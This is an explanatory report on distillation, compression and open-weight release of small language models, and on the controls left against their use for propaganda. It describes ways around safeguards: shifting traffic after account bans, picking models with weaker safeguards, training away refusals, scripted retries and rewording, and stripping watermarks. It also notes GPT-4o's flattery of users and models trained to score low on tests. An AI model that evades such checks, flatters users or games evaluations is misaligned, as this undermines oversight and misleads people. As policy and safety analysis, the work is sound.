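A determined organisation can get many exchanges past account controls. Alibaba's June figures average about 1,160 exchanges per account. If every account had eventually been banned, the detection rate would have been about 0.09% per exchange, close to the rate at which the cost becomes noticeable to the propagandist in Musser's analysis. Anthropic says that when it banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group.

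Stronger safeguards did have an effect when Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model. Zhipu gave up after the safeguards spoiled the results, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. Anthropic says Zhipu's staff chose these because they thought the safeguards were weaker. Musser's propagandist similarly leaves a monitored model for an open one.

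Most of the public replies have come from the Chinese government. On 8 September, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation. Five of them were also on Anthropic's list. The Commerce Ministry responded that the claims were groundless and that distillation is a neutral technique used worldwide, as Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* in the state-run Global Times. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. In July, it had already accused American firms of training on Chinese models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

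When Chen and Zhang's article appeared in June, Alibaba had not answered the Global Times's request for comment. In July, before Anthropic published its longer report, Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers saw no evidence for the US claims about that model and that some praised its technical innovations.

Anthropic competes with these companies, and outsiders can't check its records. It said that DeepSeek and Moonshot had secretly passed their own customers' requests to Claude, including some with sensitive data. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reports that China's internet regulator is now investigating both companies over this. The investigation suggests that Chinese officials took the claim more seriously than the American advisory, which the Commerce Ministry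 dismissed, though it doesn't prove the claim.

### Rules that could reach too far

American politicians have begun to respond. Lambert wrote in 2026 that a bill on distillation had left a congressional committee, that an executive order called for action, and that members of Congress were questioning American companies that build on Chinese models. A bill that has left committee still has to pass both chambers.

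Lambert agrees that developers should be able to stop people from breaking into their services, but wants to call such break-ins jailbreaking or abuse and keep the word "distillation" for the ordinary technique of training one model on another's outputs. Nvidia's Nemotron models learned largely from Chinese open-weight models, and Ai2's Olmo models learned from a mix of open and closed ones. If a developer uses GPT to create data for a small tool that cleans up documents, then trains a new model on the cleaned documents, it is unclear whether the new model counts as a copy of GPT. A broad law against distillation would leave many small developers unsure whether they were breaking it.

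Lambert doesn't expect Congress to ban open models outright, but worries that vague liability or heavy paperwork would drive Chinese open-weight models out of American use, and replacing them would take at least six months. Academics and small companies would lose the most, while Chinese developers would probably keep copying. Lambert develops models that depend on distillation and so has a stake in this, but the Frontier Model Forum, whose members want protection from copying, also acknowledges that the line is hard to draw.

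### Would blocking distillation reduce spam?

The accused companies want to catch up with the best American models, a goal that has little to do with spam. The Frontier Model Forum says people try to copy mathematical and scientific reasoning, coding and software tool use, image handling, and general reasoning. Its list doesn't include persuasion or everyday writing. Anthropic likewise says the campaigns targeted coding, data analysis, reasoning and the ability to work as an agent.

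Copying a model well enough to write spam takes far less effort. Musser took the $600 figure from Alpaca, which Stanford researchers made in 2023 by training a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model. Alibaba's traffic to Claude peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or 52,000 about every 25 minutes. A detection system that looks for copying on that scale could easily miss someone collecting only as many examples as Alpaca used. Hiding the model's reasoning wouldn't help either, because another model can learn to write short posts from the finished posts, which the provider has to show to its customers.

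A propagandist also doesn't need to copy a developer's model. Small models that write adequate posts have been public since at least early 2024, and sets of training examples from OpenAI's models are public too. Blocking all new distillation would leave both in circulation.

Blocking distillation could matter more for campaigns that agents run. Small models may still be too unreliable to open accounts, find conversations and post for weeks, and these tasks use the skills the Chinese companies were trying to copy. Alibaba and DeepSeek have both released small open-weight models alongside their large ones, so abilities copied from Claude could pass to a large model and then to a small one that runs on a propagandist's laptop. Anthropic's experiments also found that distillation can improve the model being trained in subjects the copied exchanges barely mention, though its examples were biology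 and hacking, not disinformation.

Nobody has published a good estimate of how much distillation improved the Chinese models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the American advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure this. In 2026, with copying on this scale under way, the best open-weight models trailed the best hosted ones by about four months. If blocking the copying doubled that gap, propagandists would get each new generation of agents about four months later than they otherwise would.

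## What controls remain once a small model's weights are public?

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can no longer watch or ban people who run the model privately. It must therefore put any protections in place before release, by training the model to refuse some requests, keeping certain abilities out of it, or setting conditions for downloading it. Governments can still regulate chips and developers after release, and email providers and social media platforms can block messages whichever model generated them.

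### Refusals after compression

Before releasing a chat model, developers usually train it to refuse harmful requests. Compression can weaken those refusals, though how much depends on the compression method and on how researchers measure the effect.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) measured how often six models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters, refused harmful requests before and after quantization. With two popular 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ, refusal rates fell by 12 to 68 percentage points in seven of the 11 compressed versions. The quality of their text held steady or improved, so a developer who checked only quality would have missed the change. With GGUF, the format that Ollama and similar programs use, refusal rates as scored by an AI judge changed by less than 3 percentage points in every model at 4 bits or more. Someone who downloads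 an ordinary 4-bit model to a laptop will therefore usually get the original model's refusals too.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, suggest that some reported losses are partly counting errors. They gave 520 harmful instructions to eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. After 4-bit NF4 quantization, the refusal rate fell by 4.7 points when measured by a program that searches replies for refusal phrases. After the researchers used human labels to correct for errors, the rise in harmful compliance was only 2.6 points. A reply that doesn't refuse may still be useless, and an earlier version of the program had missed refusals that used a curly apostrophe or began after a long preamble.

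Such errors can make a model's refusal rate appear to change when it hasn't. Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful requests both before and after compression, but compression changes its wording, so the program detects 90% of the refusals before and 80% after. The measured rate then falls from 72% to 64%.

Miscounting doesn't explain everything, however. Kadadekar found that Llama 3.2 1B's refusal rate fell by 62 points with AWQ and 68 with GPTQ, while Abbas and colleagues found a change of 0.4 points in the same model with NF4. All three methods store the weights at about 4 bits. AWQ and GPTQ use sample texts to decide how to round the weights and NF4 doesn't, which may partly explain the difference.

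Pruning also damages a model's refusals, along with many of its other abilities. Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, removed between an eighth and a quarter of the layers from four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. They then tested whether each model refused unsafe prompts and answered harmless ones. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 50% on this test, and the pruned models kept only 29% to 64% of their original margin above 50%. The pruned models also lost nearly all their ability to do maths or operate other software, and the pruned Llama produced readable JSON for only 10% of the prompts that asked for it. Until someone retrained it, such a model would have been of little use to CopyCop's operators, who already struggled with JSON. The researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases, so garbled text may account for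 some of the fall.

*Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) avoids that problem by separating refusals, harmful answers and incoherent output. It found that refusals broke down sharply once pruning had removed somewhere between 30% and 50% of the weights, and that 4-bit quantization preserved them better. Pruning can also be used to make a model safer. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), removing parts linked to unsafe behaviour cut the share of unsafe replies from 24.2% to 4.3% in one Mistral model and from 15.8% to 3.8% in another. That protects ordinary users, but a propagandist can download the unpruned version.

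### Refusals after distillation

Distillation can erode a model's refusals even when the training examples are harmless. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) took three small chat models that already refused harmful requests and trained each to imitate a larger model from the same family on about 15,000 ordinary instructions. One version presented the examples as plain text, and the other used the model's chat format, in which special markers show whose turn it is to speak. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded on the test where each retrained model worsened most.

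| Student | Test | Before distillation | After, plain text | After, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

On AdvBench, a set of blunter harmful requests, no student got worse by more than 6 points. The results for the two formats may have differed because the students had originally learned to refuse in the chat format, so new training in that format overwrote more of that learning. The plain format was safer but also improved the students' ordinary answers less.

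*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) reports milder effects, with models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 refusing 1.3 points less often than their starting models on one measure and 4.9 points less often on another. Distillation can reduce safety even when it is meant to improve it. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), only 3.1% of attempts to get around the teacher model's refusals succeeded, but this small weakness became a notable one in the student models.

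Anthropic says that the safeguards on Claude "do not transfer" when another company distils it without permission. The company has an interest in saying so, and its report includes no test of whether the copies refuse requests. The claim is still plausible, because someone who collects Claude's answers to coding questions gets very few refusals, and a careful trainer deletes those, as Hackenburg and colleagues did before they trained their small models to write political messages.

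Some safeguards are separate from a model's weights. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that about 10% of the model's replies in safety tests were unsafe with DeepSeek's risk-control system on, and more than 20% with it off. Anyone who downloads the weights runs the model without that system. A developer can publish a filter alongside its model, but users can trivially disable it, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out.

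People also remove refusals on purpose, and a small amount of further training is often enough. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of public text models have had their safeguards trained away. A propagandist can download a model that somebody else has already altered, as CopyCop's operators apparently did.

### Why refusals stop little propaganda

A model's refusals are a poor defence against disinformation even if nobody has removed them. A local campaign group might ask for 20 short comments from residents worried that a data centre will raise their electricity bills, to use as examples for its members. The Chinese operators who posted about data centres wanted much the same thing. The deception lies in who posts the comments, which the request doesn't mention.

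A model can't check what its user tells it. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) notes that safety training lets a model respond to context, but that the user supplies all of the context and can invent it. Puri gives the example of telephone fraud, whose script may sound very much like ordinary telemarketing. The dating-app studio's instructions to Claude likewise read like those of a companion app.

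Training a model to refuse all requests for political persuasion would block candidates, charities, students and speechwriters, and someone spreading disinformation could still ask for a slanted "news summary". CopyCop mostly needs articles rewritten, which is among the most ordinary uses of a language model.

Refusals are also less of an obstacle on a private machine. A hosted provider may review an account after repeated refusals, but no provider sees them when the model runs on a laptop. If a model refuses three requests in ten at random and a script retries each refused request until it succeeds, the electricity cost of 100,000 posts rises from 44 cents to about 63 cents. Real refusals are less random, so some requests would fail every time, and the operator would have to reword them.

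### Keeping an ability out of the model

A developer can try to keep a model from ever learning something dangerous, so that later training has nothing to uncover. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* with biology that might help someone make a weapon. They first checked documents against a list of suspicious terms. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, over 90% of the total, went straight into the training data. In one version of the method, they then used a small classifier to choose which of the remaining documents to remove. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power that training did.

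The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the filtered text. The models showed much less knowledge of the dangerous topics and performed about as well as before on everything else. They also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens about those topics. Earlier safeguards, which developers added to finished models, generally failed within a few hundred steps.

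Researchers disagree about how strong this protection is. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, re-examined two of the same models and found that the filtered one's advantage could disappear under a differently prepared attack. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with suppressing a subject while the model learned everything else, using medical text as a harmless stand-in. To catch up, a billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text as one protected only by filtering. Rosati and colleagues' objection might apply to this method too.

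Filtering the training data requires a developer to retrain the model from scratch. Unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose an ability, takes much less computation but usually only hides the ability. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) showed this with small models. A model trained on both English and Korean was trained further to match the outputs of one that had never been trained on Korean, until the two behaved almost identically. The bilingual model then relearned Korean far faster than the other model learned it.

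Distillation can make an unlearned ability harder to restore. Researchers first made a model unlearn Korean, then used it as the teacher for student models that started from random weights. The students copied the teacher's English, but the teacher no longer showed any Korean for them to copy. When the researchers later tried to teach the students Korean, some learned almost as slowly as a model that had never seen the language.

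Training a student from nothing is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. They set the student's starting weights to

(1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

where α runs from 0 to 1 and β sets the strength of the noise. At α = 0 the student is the unlearned model itself, with its hidden Korean intact. As α approaches 1, almost nothing of the old model remains, so the student is harder to restore but takes longer to repair. The strongest setting matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computing power. The results were weaker on a real model, Google's Gemma 2 2B. Hazardous biology and hacking became harder to relearn, but the model's score on a test of general knowledge fell by almost 5%, perhaps because the researchers could afford only a little distillation.

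The students in these experiments were as large as their teachers, so the experiments did not test distillation into a smaller model. Still, a developer that already plans to distil a large model into a small one could, with little extra work, make the teacher unlearn a hazardous capability first. Distillation removes safeguards when someone copies a model carelessly, but a developer that controls the teacher's outputs can also use it to remove such capabilities.

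### Could a developer remove persuasion?

None of these experiments tested removing a model's ability to write persuasively, which is probably harder than removing its knowledge of Korean or virology.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge, which a model learns from a small share of its documents, but fails for general tendencies such as being rude or going along with harmful requests. When other researchers filtered toxic text out of training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. The distinction is still a hypothesis, but if it holds, filtering seems unlikely to stop a model from learning to persuade. A model can learn persuasion from advertisements, sermons, job applications, court judgments, charity appeals and product reviews, and a filter that caught all of these would leave very little internet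 text to train on.

Persuading people also overlaps heavily with informing them. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, models became more persuasive when told to focus on facts and evidence. A model that couldn't use facts to support a conclusion would also be a bad tutor and legal assistant. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same difficulty in science, where harmful and harmless tasks share vocabulary and reasoning, so removing a model's ability to do the harmful tasks damages its ability to do the harmless ones.

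Removing facts from a model's training data wouldn't help much either. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt. Propagandists routinely put information in the prompt, because the story they want to spread is usually newer than the training data.

Even if a developer removed a model's ability to persuade, an attacker could try to teach it again with free material, and could find a million campaign speeches and advertisements without an expert's help. O'Brien and colleagues hope that good training data about weapons will be harder for attackers to find, and note that one research dataset and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

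A narrower filter aimed at particular opinions might be more practical, but it would create a political risk. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that the tools for removing dangerous concepts from training data can also remove viewpoints and historical events. If the developer publishes its filtered data, other companies' models may end up with the same gaps without anyone noticing. A government could use the same methods to keep information about a massacre out of its citizens' chatbots.

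### Licences, gated downloads and takedowns

A developer can try to choose who gets the model instead of changing it. With a gated download, people apply for access, and the developer or hosting site can refuse them. A licence sets out what users may do with the model. The hosting site can also take the files down.

| Control | Before anyone has a copy | After one copy has leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Gated download | The developer can reject applicants and knows who has the model | It can't reject people who get the model from someone else |
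| Licence | The developer can set terms that lawful users will follow | It can sue a company with a name and assets, but rarely an anonymous operator abroad |
| Removal by a hosting site | The site can keep the model from becoming easy to find | Copies on other sites and private machines still work |

Gating fails easily because one careless or disloyal person with access can leak the weights. If 1,000 people have access and each has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking them, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Meta's first LLaMA model leaked this way.

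Taking down a popular open-weight model comes too late, because many people have already downloaded it. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively, it restored the previous version for everyone who used the hosted model. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI cannot recall those copies.

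These controls have some use. Most people use whatever model is easiest to find, and removing one from Hugging Face makes it harder to find. Musser suspected that propagandists, too, care a lot about ease of use. A licence can also deter companies that sell influence operations openly, since they have offices and clients, though it won't deter Russia's military intelligence service.

### Watermarks and how to leave them out

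A statistical watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's choice of words. In a scheme that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the software uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half, then nudges the model towards green tokens. If a text begins "The minister", the green half might contain "denied" and "refused" and the red half "said" and "rejected". The software divides the vocabulary again for each new token, so readers see nothing odd.

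Someone with the key can count the green tokens. In a human text of n tokens, about half are green by chance. For a text with g green tokens, the test is

z = (g − n/2) / (√n / 2)

which measures how far the count lies from chance, in standard deviations. If 140 of 200 tokens are green, z is 5.7, and fewer than one human text in 100 million would score that high. A 40-token post with the same 70% share has 28 green tokens and a z of 2.5, which about one human post in 120 would reach by luck. A platform that checked a million human posts would wrongly flag about 8,000. Short posts are therefore hard to judge one at a time, though a platform could combine several from the same account.

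The software that picks each token adds the watermark, which isn't part of the weights. Anyone who runs the model can use software that doesn't add it, or have a second model reword the text, which disrupts the watermark. If most honest companies watermark their text, readers might be more likely than before to think an unmarked lie was written by a human.

Researchers have tried to put the watermark into the weights instead. Chenchen Gu and colleagues reported in 2024 that a student model trained on a watermarked teacher model's outputs can learn to produce the watermark even when run with ordinary software. The student lost the watermark after further training on normal text. Tom Sander and colleagues, also in 2024, found that training on watermarked text leaves detectable traces in the student, even when only 5% of the training text is watermarked. That could help a company prove that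 a competitor had copied its model. It is less useful against a propagandist, because investigators would first have to find the propagandist's model or collect enough of its text.

### Limits on computing power

Governments can also regulate hardware. The United States restricts exports of powerful chips, partly to prevent misuse of advanced AI, but the limits are far too high to affect small models. Lowering them would be a natural response.

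Puri tested the effect of a limit on computing power by measuring how much five ordinary uses of AI need: recognising objects for self-driving cars, predicting the shapes of proteins, transcribing customer calls, detecting spam and training a recommendation engine. Each needed more than any of the simulated campaigns. A single academic experiment in biomedicine used enough computing power to generate hundreds of millions of pieces of fake content. A limit low enough to stop propagandists would therefore also stop biologists and companies that filter spam.

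Puri simulated campaigns that only generate content, and agents need more computing power. Suppose the thousand personas described earlier make 1.8 million posts in 90 days and reread 200,000 tokens for each. An 8-billion-parameter model does about 16 billion operations per token, or 5.8 × 10²¹ in total. That would keep seven or eight old V100 chips running at full speed for the 90 days. Storing earlier work instead of recomputing it would greatly reduce the load. A rule strict enough to cover someone with eight second-hand chips would also cover most university laboratories.

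Puri also considers regulating models by what they can do, using tests of deception and persuasiveness. This fits the risk better than counting operations, but developers could train a model to do badly on the tests. Hackenburg and colleagues' results also suggest that almost any competent small model would score as persuasive on a test of short messages, so a regulator relying on that test would have to restrict nearly all of them or none.

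### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so Llama 3 8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, took about 7 × 10²³. This is about a fourteenth of the threshold, so its developer avoids the Act's strictest duties, which include assessing and reducing serious risks.

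Developers of smaller general-purpose models have lighter duties, none of which makes a model harder to use for propaganda. They must have a policy on copyright and publish a summary of their training data. They must also write technical documentation, unless they release the model under a free and open-source licence. These duties began in August 2025 for new models, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. Developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

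The marking rules are more relevant, and they also apply to open-source systems. Companies that provide systems for generating text, images, sound or video must mark the output in a way that software can detect, as far as technically feasible. Tools that only help with standard editing are exempt. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, and EU negotiators agreed to give systems already on the market until 2 December 2026. Publishers must also disclose AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

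These rules should lead to more honestly labelled material. But a man in Moscow who runs an altered Llama on his own server can leave out the mark, and he won't add a disclosure to a site that pretends to be a French newspaper. The Act does give authorities grounds to penalise companies within their reach, such as a French agency that runs fake news sites.

### Checks on email senders

Email providers can refuse a message without knowing which model wrote it, by checking whether the sender is who they claim to be. Three systems help them do this. Under SPF, the owner of a web domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its email. Under DKIM, the sending server adds a digital signature that the receiver can check. Under DMARC, the domain owner tells receivers what to do with messages that fail these checks.

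Since February 2024, Google and Yahoo have required bulk senders to use all three, include an easy way to unsubscribe, and keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.3%. Google defines a bulk sender as one that sends around 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. Google reported that Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a fall of 65%. Spam itself didn't necessarily fall that much, because some of the drop must come from honest companies setting up their signatures properly.

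A spammer can authenticate his email too, since the checks prove only which domain sent it. But then complaints count against that domain, and he has to keep replacing it. The part of the Storm network that researchers watched in 2008 sent 18 million emails on an average day. To send that many to Gmail while staying below 5,000 per domain, a spammer would need about 3,600 domains, which would cost $36,000 at $10 each. At Storm's rates, he would earn about $71 a day. He might save money by hijacking other people's domains, but a cheaper language model would not reduce the cost of the domains.

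These rules have little effect on privacy because they identify a domain rather than a person. But they burden people who run their own mail servers, and they give a few large companies a lot of power over whose email arrives.

### Checks on accounts

Social media platforms can demand more proof before someone opens an account. Prices for fake phone verifications suggest this can work. Dek and colleagues found that the average price was several dollars in Japan and Australia and around ten cents in Britain and Russia. Strict rules on buying SIM cards may explain part of the difference, but Russia also has such rules and is among the cheapest countries.

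Requiring everyone's real identity goes much further, and South Korea has tried it. From 2007 its larger websites had to verify the identity of people who posted comments. The country's regulator found that the share of abusive comments fell by only about one percentage point. In 2011 hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users of two popular sites, and in 2012 the Constitutional Court struck the law down, partly because it restricted anonymous speech. Identity checks might work better against covert foreign propaganda than against abuse, because a foreign operator would have to get a false identity. Still, the benefit in South Korea was small, and the law burdened everyone who used the sites. A dissident such as Hui Bo, whom Chinese operators harassed on X, would have even more to lose from a leaked identity file.

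Platforms can instead look for suspicious behaviour, such as hundreds of accounts that share a network address or always reply to one another. This lets people stay anonymous to the public. But the platform has to record and analyse what all its users do, and it will sometimes mistake enthusiastic volunteers for a network of fake accounts.

### Small models as filters

Small models make detection cheaper as well. A model can process all the tokens of a message at once, but generates them one at a time. At late-2026 prices, using GPT-6 Luna to give a one-word verdict on each of a million 100-token emails costs about $10.50, while using it to write a million different emails costs about $60. The defender also has to check legitimate mail, but can save money by clearing most messages with a simple list of terms and running the classifier only on the rest, as O'Brien and colleagues did with documents.

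The spammer can cut his bill to 60 cents by reusing each version 100 times, but this also helps the defender, because ordinary filters are good at spotting repetition. Puri notes that systems for making and detecting spam have developed side by side for decades, but that many organisations lack the money and staff to keep up. A small town with a public comment form, for example, probably can't afford the best filter available, as Gmail can.

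Software that tries to detect AI-written messages is a worse basis for blocking them, because many honest people now use AI to write and propagandists sometimes don't. It also makes more mistakes with some groups of writers than others. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on English essays by non-native speakers, and on average the detectors wrongly attributed 61% of the essays to AI. Newer detectors may do better, but a platform that relied on them could still wrongly block non-native speakers.

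A filter that looks for signs of fraud, such as a stranger gradually steering a conversation towards money, avoids this problem. But it needs to read the whole conversation, which is a serious intrusion if a company does it, and the company can't do it if the messages are encrypted. Small models help the defender here, because a compressed model can run on the recipient's phone, read the messages once they are decrypted, and warn the user without sending anything to a company. Google began offering this kind of scam detection in its Android messaging app in 2025. On-device detection protects privacy only as long as the warnings stay on the phone, and a government could require that the same software look for political messages and report them.
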